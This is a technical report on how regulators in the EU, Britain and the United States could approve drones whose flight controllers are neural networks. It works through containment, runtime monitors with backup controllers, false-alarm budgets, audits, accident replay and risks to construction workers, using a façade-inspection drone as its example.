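| Evidence | A declaration, backed by a design appraisal and tests of how the flight ends | Supporting evidence, such as tests, analysis or simulation | EASA verifies the design, and the authority or its designated body validates the rest |

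A remote failure is unlikely to happen to any one drone but may happen several times across all the drones of a type.

Low and medium containment allow the drone to leave its volume equally often. Medium containment also requires a drone that leaves its volume to come down inside the buffer, whichever single part has failed.

Even low containment can set a stricter limit than the SAIL. The fenced flight in Case A is at SAIL II, which permits one loss of control in 100 hours. Under the numerical option for low containment, the drone may leave its volume only once in 1,000 hours. If it lost control once every 100 hours, at least nine in ten of those losses would have to end inside the volume.

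The option based on single failures fits a network badly, because EASA does not count development errors as failures.

The software rule closes part of that gap at the medium and high levels. It applies to any software in which a development error could "directly" lead the drone outside the buffer. This clearly includes a network with sole control of the motors, but the established software standards don't suit networks well.

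An independent termination system can take over this burden, and it is EASA's first suggestion for keeping a drone inside the buffer. Suppose a small separate computer reads its own satellite receiver, compares the position with the boundary and cuts the motors if the drone crosses it. An error in the network could then take the drone to the boundary but not much further, so it would no longer lead directly to flight outside the buffer. The recognised standard would apply to the termination computer's short program instead. The authority would have to agree with this reading of "directly", though EASA's suggestion supports it.

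The argument depends on the two computers being independent. If both used the same position estimate, one error in it could send the drone over the street and also prevent the termination. The network must also be unable to restore motor power.

EASA also suggests a second, independent flight controller for emergencies, or a tether. The tether must withstand 1.5 times the highest load the operator expects, and the propellers must not be able to cut it. It could easily snag on scaffolding, but on an open site it would contain the drone without relying on its software.

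Containment mainly protects the area beyond the buffer. In Case B, the buffer covers the street, so a termination system that works perfectly may still drop the drone on the pavement. The ground risk class already accounts for the people there.

### Room to stop

A backup that brakes must start early enough to finish inside the limit. For a drone flying towards the edge at speed $v$, with a total delay $t$ and braking $a$, the distance is

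$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 4 m/s², this gives

$$10 \times 0.5 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 4} = 5 + 12.5 = 17.5\ \text{m}$$

At 10 m/s, the monitor therefore has to switch at least 17.5 m before the edge. This distance falls to 5.6 m at 5 m/s and rises to 60 m at 20 m/s. Flying slower usually shortens it more than a faster monitor does. At 10 m/s, halving the delay shortens it by 2.5 m, while halving the speed shortens it by almost 12 m.

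The formula assumes a steady speed during the delay, but a malfunctioning network might be accelerating the drone. If the drone speeds up at 4 m/s² for that half second, it covers 5.5 m, reaches 12 m/s and needs another 18 m to stop, for a total of 23.5 m. A designer who can't rule this out should use the larger figure.

The drone has much less room beside the façade, where its blades are 1.55 m from the wall when it hovers in its intended position. With the same delay and braking, the backup can prevent contact only if the drone is approaching at less than about 2 m/s. Cutting the delay to 0.1 s raises this limit to about 3 m/s. At 5 m/s, braking alone takes 3.1 m, so the drone would hit the wall even if the backup took over instantly.

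Delay also matters if the system cuts the motors. In the earlier ballistic calculation, a drone travelling at 20 m/s at a height of 40 m crashed about 58 m from where its motors were cut. A half-second delay before the cut adds 10 m, and an operator who needs medium containment has to include that distance in the buffer.

### When ending the flight counts as losing control

EASA counts an unplanned flight termination as a loss of control, even inside the operational volume. Suppose a monitor needlessly ends one flight every 500 hours:

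$$\frac{1}{500} = 2 \times 10^{-3}\ \text{losses of control per flight hour}$$

This is twice the SAIL III limit of one per 1,000 hours, before the designer has counted a single real fault.

False terminations are hard to avoid because a monitor makes so many checks. At ten checks a second, it makes 36 million in 1,000 hours. If the checks were independent and any one of them could end the flight, averaging less than one false termination per 1,000 hours would require a false-alarm rate below one in 36 million checks. Requiring five bad readings in a row can reduce false alarms, but a drone flying at 10 m/s would travel another 4 m between the first reading and the fifth.

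Switching to a backup controller is different because, under EASA's definitions, a contingency procedure can return the drone to normal flight or end the flight safely. EASA also lists a failure that a backup system can manage as an example of an abnormal situation in which the operation is still in control. A false alarm that makes the cascade hover the drone, or land it safely as planned, may therefore delay the contractor by only a few minutes. EASA's glossary mentions contingency procedures that the drone itself carries out only in connection with autonomous flights, so the operator of a piloted drone would do well to write the switch into the crew's procedures.

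The designer can put these effects into one budget:

$$\text{loss rate} = s\,q + m + t$$

Here $s$ is how often the monitor switches per hour, $q$ is the chance that the backup then fails, $m$ is the rate of dangerous commands that the monitor misses, and $t$ is the rate of unplanned terminations. Suppose the monitor makes one false switch every 10 hours and one false termination every 5,000 hours, catches 95% of dangerous commands, and hands over to a backup that fails once in 500 switches. The outcome depends on the network:

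| Dangerous commands from the network | Losses per hour without the monitor | Losses per hour with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 5,000 hours | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| Once in 100 hours | 0.01 | 0.0009 |

The monitor doubles the loss rate of a good network because its mistakes cause more losses than it prevents. But it makes a bad network about eleven times safer, enough to meet the SAIL III limit. The strongest reason for fitting a monitor is that the designer rarely knows which kind of network the drone has.

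The designer could support the backup's figure of one failure in 500 handovers by running 1,500 deliberate handovers without a loss, based on the rule of three. Those tests would have to include steep tilts and strong gusts, because recovering from a false alarm in calm air is much easier.

### Warnings and interventions in practice

Reported false-alarm rates are far too high for automatic flight termination. *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) tests a warning system on data from four real quadrotors, including 91 losses of control. As a drone nears instability, it takes longer to settle after each small disturbance, so successive readings become more alike. The monitor measures this similarity in the differences between motor speeds and gives up to 0.9 seconds of warning. It needs no model of the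 aircraft or examples of crashes.

On one drone, the monitor detected every flyaway and correctly cleared 92% of normal flights. If flights last 20 minutes, false alarms in the other 8% would occur about once every four flight hours. A contractor might tolerate switching to a backup that often, but terminating flights that often would be more than twice the rate that even SAIL I permits, one loss of control per 10 hours. Van Beers and colleagues also exclude sudden events such as collisions, which give no gradual warning.

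*Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) reports that a monitor detected 93.84% of anomalies in simulation, with a false-positive rate of 2.33%. Catching more faults can mean more false alarms. In *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026), a monitor for damaged blades had a false-alarm rate of 20.4% when set to catch 80% of faults, and 69.4% when set to catch 95%. The paper calls the 80% setting acceptable because missed faults are worse than false alarms. That reasoning is sound for a maintenance warning but not for a system that cuts the motors.

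A designer can also avoid abrupt switching by blending the two controllers' commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{main}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}$$

where $\lambda$ rises from near 0 to 1 as the aircraft approaches a limit. To find out how close it is, the software repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state and checks that it would end safely.

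The system was tested on a modified F-16 in September 2024, over five flights with 14 test points. The pilot tried to break limits on height, position and g-force, and the system passed every test, although the g-force exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond to each command. In earlier tests, a quadrotor stopped from over 100 km/h without crossing a virtual fence. The untrusted controller in both cases was a human pilot, so the results provide little evidence about a network that sends hundreds of commands a second.

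A related method, the safety filter, uses a barrier function to find the smallest change that makes a command safe. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes real flights in which a filter intervened many times for short periods to steer a drone around and over obstacles in a hallway. The barrier value dipped slightly below zero at times because of modelling errors and changing observations, but the drone still met the original constraints. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a filter guided a drone past obstacles in three real flights. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's state 240 times a second, so these flights did not test the filter with poor satellite reception.

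Filters can intervene often. In a case with several obstacles in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026), the filter or the acceleration limit changed the command at 40.8% of recorded times. The drone stayed clear of the obstacles, but its tracking error rose from 0.044 m to 0.747 m. The planned path ran through the forbidden regions, so a sensible façade route should need far fewer corrections. If it needed about as many, an authority would need better evidence about the filter than about the network, because the filter would determine many of the important commands.

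### Monitoring the operating limits

In *Machine Learning Applications in Unmanned Aviation*, Schopferer and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center argue that monitors could make machine learning easier to approve under SORA. If a certifiable monitor enforces the operating limits that SORA already imposes, the learned component only has to work within them. A designer could then use a specialised network for daylight or for one phase of flight, and the monitor would trigger a mitigation whenever the drone left those conditions. The team has used a hardware monitor in flight tests on an unmanned helicopter.

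For the façade drone, a monitor could hand over control to the cascade when the battery falls below 30% or the measured wind exceeds 9 m/s. These rules are easy to write and test, but they can't stop the network from giving a bad command on a calm day with a full battery, and a wind sensor may register a gust only after it has hit the drone. Schopferer and colleagues list how to define and monitor the intended behaviour of a learned component as an open question.

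The designer can combine several checks. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses vision-based landing as its example and recommends monitoring the operating conditions and checking for inputs unlike the training data and for abnormal activity in the network or its outputs. On the façade drone, a direct limit on tilt and distance from the wall would still be the easiest check to justify, because it works whatever caused the bad command.

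Some monitors are also learned. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a learned filter that steered a palm-sized quadrotor around obstacles. In tests on a ground robot, learned filters sometimes indicated that the robot had left the predicted safe set. No guarantee applies outside that set, and an extra physical margin helped to prevent a collision. A designer who used such a filter would have to assure a second network.

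### Shared faults and states beyond recovery

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in a planned flight test. A neural network would steer one aircraft into formation with another, while a filter prevented collisions and kept the aircraft inside its test area. A separate monitor would keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

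Their method examines each command in the system and asks how it could be unsafe. Applied to the façade drone's switch, it gives:

| Problem with the switch | Example |
|---|---|
| It happens when there is no danger | A sensor spike interrupts a flight in calm air |
| It doesn't happen when it should | A frozen position reading still shows the drone 2 m from the wall |
| It happens too late | The drone is already approaching the wall at 4 m/s |
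| The backup has control too briefly | The network takes over again during the same gust |

The analysis includes faults in the filter. If an error stopped the filter from correcting the network, it would have to send a signal that automatically gave control to the safety pilot. The façade drone's pilot is on the ground and may react too slowly, so it would be better for the cascade to take over whenever the monitor stops reporting that it is healthy. Hobbs and colleagues also want designers to set acceptable rates of missed detections and false alarms, but propose no figures.

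In the planned test, the network, the filter, the envelope monitor and the pilot all receive the same position reports, so a fault in those reports could defeat several layers of protection at once. Suppose the façade drone's estimator gives a dangerously wrong position once in 2,000 hours. If the network, monitor and cascade all rely on that estimator, improving the monitor will not prevent the accidents these errors cause.

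A separate laser sensor could detect the error. But if the laser fails once in 500 hours, the two readings will disagree about once in 400 hours, usually because the laser is wrong. Ending the flight each time would exceed the SAIL III limit. The drone could instead land using only its tilt and height sensors, as long as the operational volume has room for it to drift with the wind.

Some states are beyond recovery even with perfect sensors. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft at the minimum safe distance from another but closing too fast to avoid a collision. Van Beers and colleagues point out that a position monitor can miss a similar danger in the drone's rotation. If the network spins the drone at 400 degrees per second, a delay of 0.1 s adds 40 degrees of tilt. With that delay, a monitor that switches to the cascade at 35 degrees would transfer control at 75 degrees,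 so it must also measure the rotation rate.

A backup also can't compensate for broken hardware it shares with the network. If a motor stops, an ordinary cascade will probably lose control too, and a parachute may be the only remaining protection. For other emergencies, the designer can find the limits beyond which the cascade can't recover by starting it from thousands of simulated tilts, spins and speeds, then repeating the borderline cases with a real drone above a net.

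## Evidence from authorisations and accidents in practice

An authority must still decide whether the tests, proofs and monitor designs it receives are enough for approval. Past approvals help to show what evidence authorities accept as enough, although each one covers a particular aircraft in a particular kind of operation. They also show how much of a successful case can depend on something other than the controller.

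### A university's application in Luxembourg

In *On SORA for High-Risk UAV Operations under New EU Regulations*, Habibi, Rao and colleagues (2023) describe how their robotics group at the University of Luxembourg obtained permission to fly multirotors on its campus. The group applied under the version of SORA that preceded 2.5. The drones flew within sight, on a conventional autopilot with satellite and inertial sensors. One stated purpose was "controller modification (manual or automatic)".

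The authority approved flights by a team that openly planned to modify its controllers, which is closer to approving a learned controller than most approvals of a finished product would be. But the paper does not mention learned control, so the case is not a precedent for approving a neural network.

The campus is near an airport, in controlled airspace, so the initial air risk class was ARC-d. The team closed off the ground under the drones with barricades, blocked building entrances during flights, and posted one observer on the ground and another on a roof. That gave a ground risk class of 2. With ARC-d, the result would still have been SAIL VI, the level at which EASA now expects a type certificate.

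The team tied each drone to a heavy weight with a 30 m tether, set a software boundary at the same distance and proposed to notify the airport. Crewed aircraft may not fly below 150 m there, so a tethered drone could hardly meet one. The team used this argument, which did not depend on how well the drone flew, to lower the air risk to ARC-b and the flights to SAIL II.

The airspace next to the site was also ARC-d, which called for enhanced containment under the older version. Habibi and colleagues put the chance of a drone leaving its volume below one in 10,000 flight hours. They attribute this to the tether, the software boundary and a termination switch on the remote controller, without showing a calculation. It is easy to see how a tether could support such a figure. Suppose an experimental controller pulls the tether tight once in ten hours, and the tether or its anchor gives way once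 in a thousand pulls:

$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{1000} = 10^{-4}\ \text{escapes per flight hour}$$

A controller that bad would be useless for work, but the drone would still stay on the site. The team would have needed about 30,000 flight hours without a loss to support the same figure.

The method doesn't carry over easily to the façade drone. To reach a point 40 m up and 30 m to one side of its anchor, a drone needs a tether of

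$$\sqrt{40^2 + 30^2} = 50\ \text{m}$$

and near the ground that tether would let it travel 50 m in any open direction. The fence would have to stand further out than that. A contractor could use a shorter tether and move the anchor along the wall, if the scaffolding allowed it, but this would slow the job down.

### What took the effort

Habibi and colleagues found that describing the operation was the hardest part of the application. Each new mitigation required technical details and procedures they hadn't foreseen, so they had to revise the description again. They also complain that the guidance was vague, with no examples of what would satisfy each objective, and that no certified drones were available to simplify the case. They don't say how many hours the work took.

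Most of what they wrote concerned people and procedures, including an operations manual, a training manual, an emergency response plan, pre-flight and post-flight checklists, staff training records and a privacy procedure. They also considered the most likely single failures: a faulty autopilot component, a lost radio link, lost satellite positioning, a bad battery, and damage to a propeller or the airframe. They did not list a bad command from a working controller, and arguably didn't need to at SAIL II with a tether.

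The team's modification form would be useful to anyone flying a learned controller. For each modification, it recorded the date, the parts changed, the autopilot software and a new configuration number, which the flight logbook then recorded for each flight. If the form also had a line for the network's parameter file, an authority could tell which flight hours belonged to which network. SORA does not require operators to add that line at this level.

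An applicant today could not copy the file unchanged because the method has changed. The team examined the area within 360 m, the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at its top speed of 2 m/s, but the current method requires at least 5 km. The older version also adjusted the ground risk score for an emergency response plan, and the current one does not.

The case also provides little evidence of how often similar applications succeed. A university has reasons to publish its method, but a company that spent a year on a hazard assessment has reasons to keep it from competitors, and a rejected applicant gains little by describing the rejection. Habibi and colleagues believed theirs was the first technical examination of the SORA process. An applicant with a neural controller therefore has reason not to assume that any published approval is typical.

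### Flying out of sight in the United States

In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations covers small drones flown within the crew's sight. For flights beyond sight, operators obtain FAA approvals that DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes as a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions".

Part 107 already relies on declarations for some flights over people. Under the eCFR section *Declaration of compliance*, an applicant declares that a small drone meets the requirements for Category 2 or Category 3 operations, and the declaration requires FAA acceptance.

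The proposed Part 108 rules would replace case-by-case permission for most drone flights beyond visual line of sight. The FAA (2025) published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and received more than a million comments. It later reopened the comment period, in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, to ask again about right of way and how aircraft should make themselves electronically visible. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final rule had been under federal review since 10 July. Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026.

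Until the final rule appears, designers have only the proposal to work from. It would let drones of up to 1,320 lb (about 600 kg) fly at up to 400 ft without a traditional airworthiness certificate. The manufacturer would test the aircraft against FAA-accepted industry standards, set its operating limits and submit a declaration of compliance.

The operator would need either a permit or a certificate. According to DLA Piper, a permit for aerial surveying would cover up to 25 active drones, each weighing up to 110 lb, over areas up to the third of five population density categories. A larger fleet, a heavier drone or a denser area would require a certificate, for which the FAA would review the operation more thoroughly and expect a safety management system. If the FAA treated the job as surveying, the façade contractor could probably work in the suburbs on a permit but would need a certificate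 near the city centre.

The proposal would also change what happens when a learned controller behaves incorrectly. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, flight coordinators would oversee the drones and intervene if necessary, but would not need a pilot certificate. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". DLA Piper's later summary of the comments (2025) reports that many operators objected because coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system and could not fly the drone directly.

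A flight coordinator might have no equivalent of the spring-loaded switch that lets RAPTOR's pilot return to conventional control. The coordinator could order the drone to hover or land, but the same neural network would carry out the order. Flying a neural controller under these rules would therefore require a monitor that automatically switches to a backup.

Some operators who already hold waivers would prefer to keep them. DLA Piper reports that industry associations asked the FAA for a simpler route into Part 108 for operators with a proven safety record under a waiver. The request is sensible for conventional drones, but the record of a drone with a learned controller should count only if the operator can show that the same network flew the hours under the waiver.

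### The same façade flight under three systems

Britain has applied its own version of the method, UK SORA, since April 2025. The British, EU and proposed American systems differ most clearly when the façade drone flies out of sight behind the building with no observer there. Under the EU rules, the air risk alone makes that flight SAIL IV.

| System | Evidence for the design | Difficulty for a learned controller |
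|---|---|---|
| EU | EASA issues a design verification report | EASA's design requirements under SORA do not mention machine learning |
| Britain, at SAIL IV | An airworthiness standard or 30,000 flight hours, together with a safety assessment and a strategy for detecting failures | The network has to stay the same for all 30,000 hours |
| United States, as proposed | The manufacturer declares compliance with standards that the FAA has accepted | The standards would have to cover how a network can fail |

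The British alternative suits a designer with a large fleet and a finished network. The British regulator has also doubted the value of operating hours for software more openly than the others, so an applicant should expect questions about what happened during those hours.

Under the American proposal, Part 108, the authority would do the least checking at the time of approval. In the EU, an operator flying the drone over the busy street with no credit for reducing the ground risk would need a type certificate for it. Under Part 108, a certificated operator would face closer review of the operation, but the drone would still enter service on its manufacturer's declaration.

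A declaration can be good evidence if the standard behind it is demanding, which depends on the people who write the standard. A requirement that the drone hold its position in a specified gust near a wall can test a neural controller in the same way as any other. But if the standard relies on software records that assume a programmer wrote each function, the manufacturer of a neural controller may be unable to comply, or may comply only formally, by documenting just the code that runs the network.

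### The FAA's position on learned control

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, which stays fixed in service. Those regulations require a system to perform its intended function and keep the effects of failures acceptable, however it was built. The FAA does not consider the existing software guidance adequate, because of the traceability problem. *Technical Discipline*, a page by the agency's machine-learning adviser, also states that safety assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

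A designer may record flight data, retrain the network and release an update, but the FAA wants each new version to go through safety assurance. It acknowledges that this limits how often designers can release updates, and says future methods should describe how much checking is proportionate for a revision.

Learning AI, which keeps changing in service, is a lower priority. In July 2024, the FAA expected it to remain at the earliest stage of research for more than three years and suggested that such systems might need new regulations, such as a requirement for recurrent certification. The FAA estimated that internationally agreed methods for learned AI in highly critical systems would take three to five years, putting them in 2027 at the earliest. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project,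 still describes uncertainty about how to certify AI for uses such as autonomous flight control and recommends new AI-specific standards.

The FAA suggests that for small uncrewed aircraft, software assurance Level D "may be appropriate for systems that could lead to loss of control". That would remove the main obstacle to applying the Level D proposal by Dmitriev and colleagues to flight controllers. Normally, a network that can flip the aircraft is too critical for Level D. Together, the FAA's suggestion and the proposal may offer a workable American route to certifying a small drone with a neural flight controller.

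This route would produce little evidence, though, because Level D records would show little about how the network behaves in a gust. The FAA presents small drones partly as a way to gain experience before anyone puts similar systems on passenger aircraft. That is reasonable if the early flights are over empty ground, but harder to defend if they are over a street.

The roadmap describes three uses of AI that the agency expects to study first: solving equations that would normally take too long to solve in flight, recognising features in images, and perceiving the surroundings. A network trained to imitate a slow predictive controller would fit the first use, but one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise reward doesn't fit any of the three well.

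The FAA also asks why, in runtime assurance, a controller that can guarantee safety is only the backup. For the façade drone, a designer might answer that the cascade can brake and hover safely but holds its position less tightly in gusts, so the photographs are less sharp. The designer should have flight data to support this. If the photographs are just as sharp with the cascade flying, there is no reason to accept the risk of the network.

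In its plans for certification projects, the FAA wanted applicants to disclose any use of AI early and expected to be directly involved, because the technology is novel. Under a Part 108 declaration, however, the manufacturer judges compliance first and the FAA then accepts the result. Unless the final rule or the standards require disclosure, the FAA could accept a drone without learning that a neural network flies it, much as a national authority in the EU can at SAIL III.

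### Testing the whole aircraft

The FAA has also certified, or set out to certify, drones by testing the complete aircraft in flight. The FAA (2022) published special criteria for one such drone, the Wingcopter 198 US, which include durability and reliability testing. After comments on its first version, the agency based those tests on prescribed limitations instead of population density. The criteria specify what the manufacturer must demonstrate, but they are not an approval or evidence that the aircraft passed.

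One criterion requires the manufacturer to demonstrate the aircraft's performance, manoeuvrability, stability and control throughout the envelope in its flight manual, at 5% or more above its maximum weight, "with no loss of control or loss of flight" (FAA, 2022). This test works for any controller, because the tester doesn't need to know how the controller produces its commands.

For the façade drone, 5% is a small margin. At 2.52 kg instead of 2.4 kg, its thrust-to-weight ratio falls from 2.04 to

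$$\frac{48}{2.52 \times 9.81} \approx 1.94$$

which is well inside the range of 1.5 to 5 on which RAPTOR trained. The drone would probably pass, and the pass would reveal little about the combinations that are likelier to defeat a network, such as a weak battery, a heavy camera and a gust at the corner of the building. A test plan for a learned controller could keep the FAA's pass criterion and choose harder conditions, ideally ones that a simulator has already picked out as borderline.

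### Audits after approval

An authorisation reflects an authority's judgement at the time it was granted. Flight Safety Foundation's *Closing the Gap Between Approval and Assurance* (2026) looks at operators who obtain approval under SORA and then undergo regular audits under an industry standard called BARS-RPAS. These operators, many of them in the humanitarian sector, had complained that the two systems' assessments of the same flights were confusing and poorly aligned.

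A working group compared SORA and BARS. Members who knew SORA looked for a safety objective to match each BARS requirement, and members who knew BARS did the reverse. The group limited the comparison to SAIL III, partly because it considered the measures for SAIL I and II too limited to compare meaningfully. In its example of a SAIL III flight, a 3 m drone with a parachute inspects power lines out of sight over sparsely populated countryside.

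The Flight Safety Foundation concluded that SORA and BARS cannot be matched item by item but share the same aims. SORA's objectives are broader. It requires operational procedures in general, while BARS requires specific ones, such as how to charge batteries. SORA also concentrates on the decision to authorise, while BARS auditors return periodically to check that the operator still complies. The foundation suggests that authorities could use the BARS audit programme as a guide for their own supervision.

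The Flight Safety Foundation runs BARS, so it has an interest in finding the standard useful. But its case for more checking after approval has some outside support. In a survey covering Europe, Africa, North America, the Middle East and Asia, aviation authorities recognised oversight after authorisation as a key challenge. The survey had only 18 responses, and the foundation wants a larger, statistically representative one.

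Periodic audits would suit learned controllers, because a new parameter file does not visibly change the aircraft. The group compared training, communications, the control link, crew fatigue, maintenance and emergencies, but not flight control software. An auditor who covered only those topics could miss that the operator had replaced the neural network.

The fix is cheap. The operator would keep a list of approved parameter files with their digital fingerprints, and the auditor would read the fingerprint from a few drones chosen at random. Suppose a contractor has 25 drones and five of them carry an unapproved network. An auditor who checks one drone has a 20% chance of finding the problem, and one who checks six has about a 78% chance:

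$$1 - \frac{20}{25}\cdot\frac{19}{24}\cdot\frac{18}{23}\cdot\frac{17}{22}\cdot\frac{16}{21}\cdot\frac{15}{20} \approx 0.78$$

Since the check takes a minute or two per drone, there is little reason not to check all 25.

### Reports of accidents and near misses

The Flight Safety Foundation also recommends comparing drone safety controls with documented incidents to find out whether the controls work. An authority needs the number of incidents and the hours flown to do this. Under the American proposal, according to the FAA, operators would report the flight hours of each drone, along with losses of control or communication, unplanned and precautionary landings, malfunctions that take a drone into unauthorised areas, and any operation that causes more than $500 in property damage.

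Imagine 25 façade drones that each fly five hours a day on 200 days a year, for a total of 25,000 hours, with three losses of control. The rule of three applies only to a record without losses. With three, the 95% upper limit on the rate is

$$\frac{7.75}{25{,}000} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{-4}\ \text{losses of control per flight hour}$$

or about one in 3,200 hours. That would satisfy the SAIL III limit of one in 1,000 but not the SAIL IV limit of one in 10,000.

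Now suppose the company replaced the network halfway through the year and all three losses came afterwards. The limit on the new network's loss rate is then about one in 1,600 hours, twice the limit for the whole year, while the old network flew 12,500 hours without a loss. This difference can't be seen in the yearly total. The FAA lists the drone's make, model and registration number among the details that operators would report, but leaves configuration records with the manufacturer. An analyst would have to combine the operator's reports with those records to notice that the new network was worse.

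After a single accident, investigators need much more detail. Here the consistency of a frozen network helps. If the drone recorded everything the network received, an investigator can run those inputs through the parameter file again and compare the results with the recorded commands:

| Result of the replay | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The commands differ from the recording | The drone carried a different file, or its processor or software malfunctioned |
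| The commands match, but the inputs were wrong | A sensor or the estimator misled the network |
| The commands match, and the inputs were right | The network commanded the motion itself, perhaps in conditions its training didn't cover |

For a network with a memory, such as RAPTOR, the recording has to begin when the network starts, because its behaviour in the last few seconds depends on all its earlier inputs. A drone that stores 20 four-byte numbers 250 times a second needs only 24 MB for a 20-minute flight. The Luxembourg team committed to saving all flight logs related to an incident for the authorities, and an authority could ask that these include the network's inputs.

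The third result leaves the investigator with the most work. The investigator can say what the network did but may be unable to say why, and a simulation of the same gust might show that the cascade would have crashed too. Designers can learn a great deal about the first two results from accident reports on conventional drones, since bad sensors and wrong software versions affect every kind of controller, but they can't learn from those reports how often the third occurs.

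## Safety of workers on construction sites

Workers on a building site are usually closer to the drone than anyone else, but SORA's safety targets don't cover them once they count as involved persons. EASA adds only in a footnote that the operator should reduce the risks to involved persons appropriately, for example through procedures, and that these people should give informed consent, but it sets no limit on how often the drone may harm them.

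Suppose the fenced site in Case A covers 10,000 m² and has 40 workers spread evenly across it. A crash of the façade drone could affect 6.5 m², which contains 0.026 workers on average. SAIL II permits one loss of control per 100 flight hours. If each one ended in a crash on the site and every impact killed, the result would be

$$0.01 \times 0.026 = 2.6 \times 10^{-4}\ \text{deaths per flight hour}$$

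or 260 times the target for bystanders. With 100 flight hours a year, each worker would face a risk of death of about 1 in 1,500 a year. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has long treated 1 in 1,000 a year as roughly the most that any worker should face. A good drone will lose control far less often than SAIL II permits, and some workers will be under cover, but SORA leaves it to other law to make sure of that.

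### Consent and instructions

Under the EU drone rules, people are uninvolved if they are not taking part in the operation or do not know the operator's instructions and safety precautions. According to the European guidance on this definition, people should explicitly consent to being involved, which can be as little as agreeing that the drone may fly overhead, and should receive clear instructions on what to do if it behaves unexpectedly. Each person should broadly understand the risks, and the pilot should ask a few simple questions to check that the instructions were clear, so a notice on the site gate would not be enough.

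The worker must also be able to follow the instructions. A welder behind a visor can't see the drone drifting closer, and a scaffolder clipped to a rail can't run. Someone who has been briefed may later be doing a task that prevents them from acting on the briefing, so the operator should check what people are doing before each flight as well as who has signed.

It is harder to tell whether an employee has agreed freely. Under the guidance, people must be able to refuse to take part without being excluded from the activity they came for. On a building site that activity is their job, so a bricklayer who would lose a day's pay by refusing has no real choice. A fairer arrangement would offer other paid work outside the buffer during the flight to anyone who refuses, and would let them give their refusal to someone other than their own foreman.

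If refusing is that easy, some people will refuse. Even if each of the 40 workers is 98% likely to agree, the chance that all of them do is only

$$0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$$

If one person refuses to sign and stays on the site, the density of uninvolved people is 100 per km², which would raise the ground risk class from 1 to 4 and, for a flight within sight, the SAIL from II to III. The contractor therefore has a strong incentive to collect every signature. An authority could reasonably ask how many people have ever refused. If nobody has refused in a year of flights, that may reflect pressure to sign more than the drone's safety.

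The American rules for small drones rely much less on consent. Under Part 107, agreeing to the flight does not make a worker a participant, because the FAA reserves that status for people needed to fly the drone safely. The drone may fly over other workers only if they are under a suitable roof or inside a stationary vehicle, or if the drone meets one of the categories for flight over people. One of these, Category 3, allows flights over a closed site where everyone knows a drone may pass overhead, but limits how badly the drone could injure them.

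### Ways a drone can injure a worker

The Category 3 limit is an injury no worse than a rigid object would cause by transferring about 34 J of energy. The standard European test for industrial helmets has long used a 5 kg weight dropped from 1 m, which delivers 49 J. The 2.4 kg façade drone reaches that energy after falling only 2.1 m. From its planned height of 34 m, it could arrive with

$$2.4 \times 9.81 \times 34 \approx 800\ \text{J}$$

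Air resistance would lower this figure, and a drone that bends or breaks transfers less of its energy than a solid weight. Even so, a helmet is not an adequate safeguard against this drone, though a strong canopy or an empty drop zone would be.

Workers on scaffolding face a different danger, because the drone can hit them without falling. If its blades are 1.55 m from the scaffold and a bad command sends it sideways at 3 m/s, they reach the scaffold in about half a second. The worker has little time to move and often nowhere to go. SORA's buffers don't protect this worker, who is at the edge of the operational volume, because they are designed to protect people outside it.

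A drone can also cause an accident while flying correctly. A person who looks up for two seconds while walking at 1.4 m/s covers almost 3 m without watching the ground, which is enough to reach an unguarded edge or step behind a reversing excavator. Rotor noise can also mask a shouted warning. Neither would count as a loss of control, so a record of 3,000 flight hours without a loss of control does not measure these risks. The contractor can measure distraction by having an observer count how often people stop or look up, then comparing the first week of flights with the fourth.

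### Who has to assess the risk

EASA tells operators that completing SORA does not replace their duties under other law. On a building site, the most important of these duties belong to employers, and an employee's consent does not remove them.

| | Who assesses the risk | What they write down | Questions about how the software was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Every employer. On sites with more than one contractor, coordinators appointed by the client or project supervisor organise safety across the site | Each employer's risk assessment, and usually a safety and health plan for the site | None |
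| Britain | Every employer. The principal contractor plans safety for the whole site | A risk assessment, in writing if the employer has five or more employees, and a construction phase plan | None, but control systems must be safe |
| United States | Every employer, for the hazards its employees face | A safety programme, but no general risk assessment document | None |

In the EU, Directive 89/391/EEC makes employers responsible for safety in every aspect of the work. They must avoid risks where possible, deal with the rest at their source, and prioritize measures that protect everyone over personal equipment such as helmets. For a façade flight, clearing the ground under the drone therefore takes priority over handing out hard hats. Directive 92/57/EEC adds rules for construction sites, which require collective protection against falling objects where technically feasible, and covered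 walkways or closed-off danger areas where necessary.

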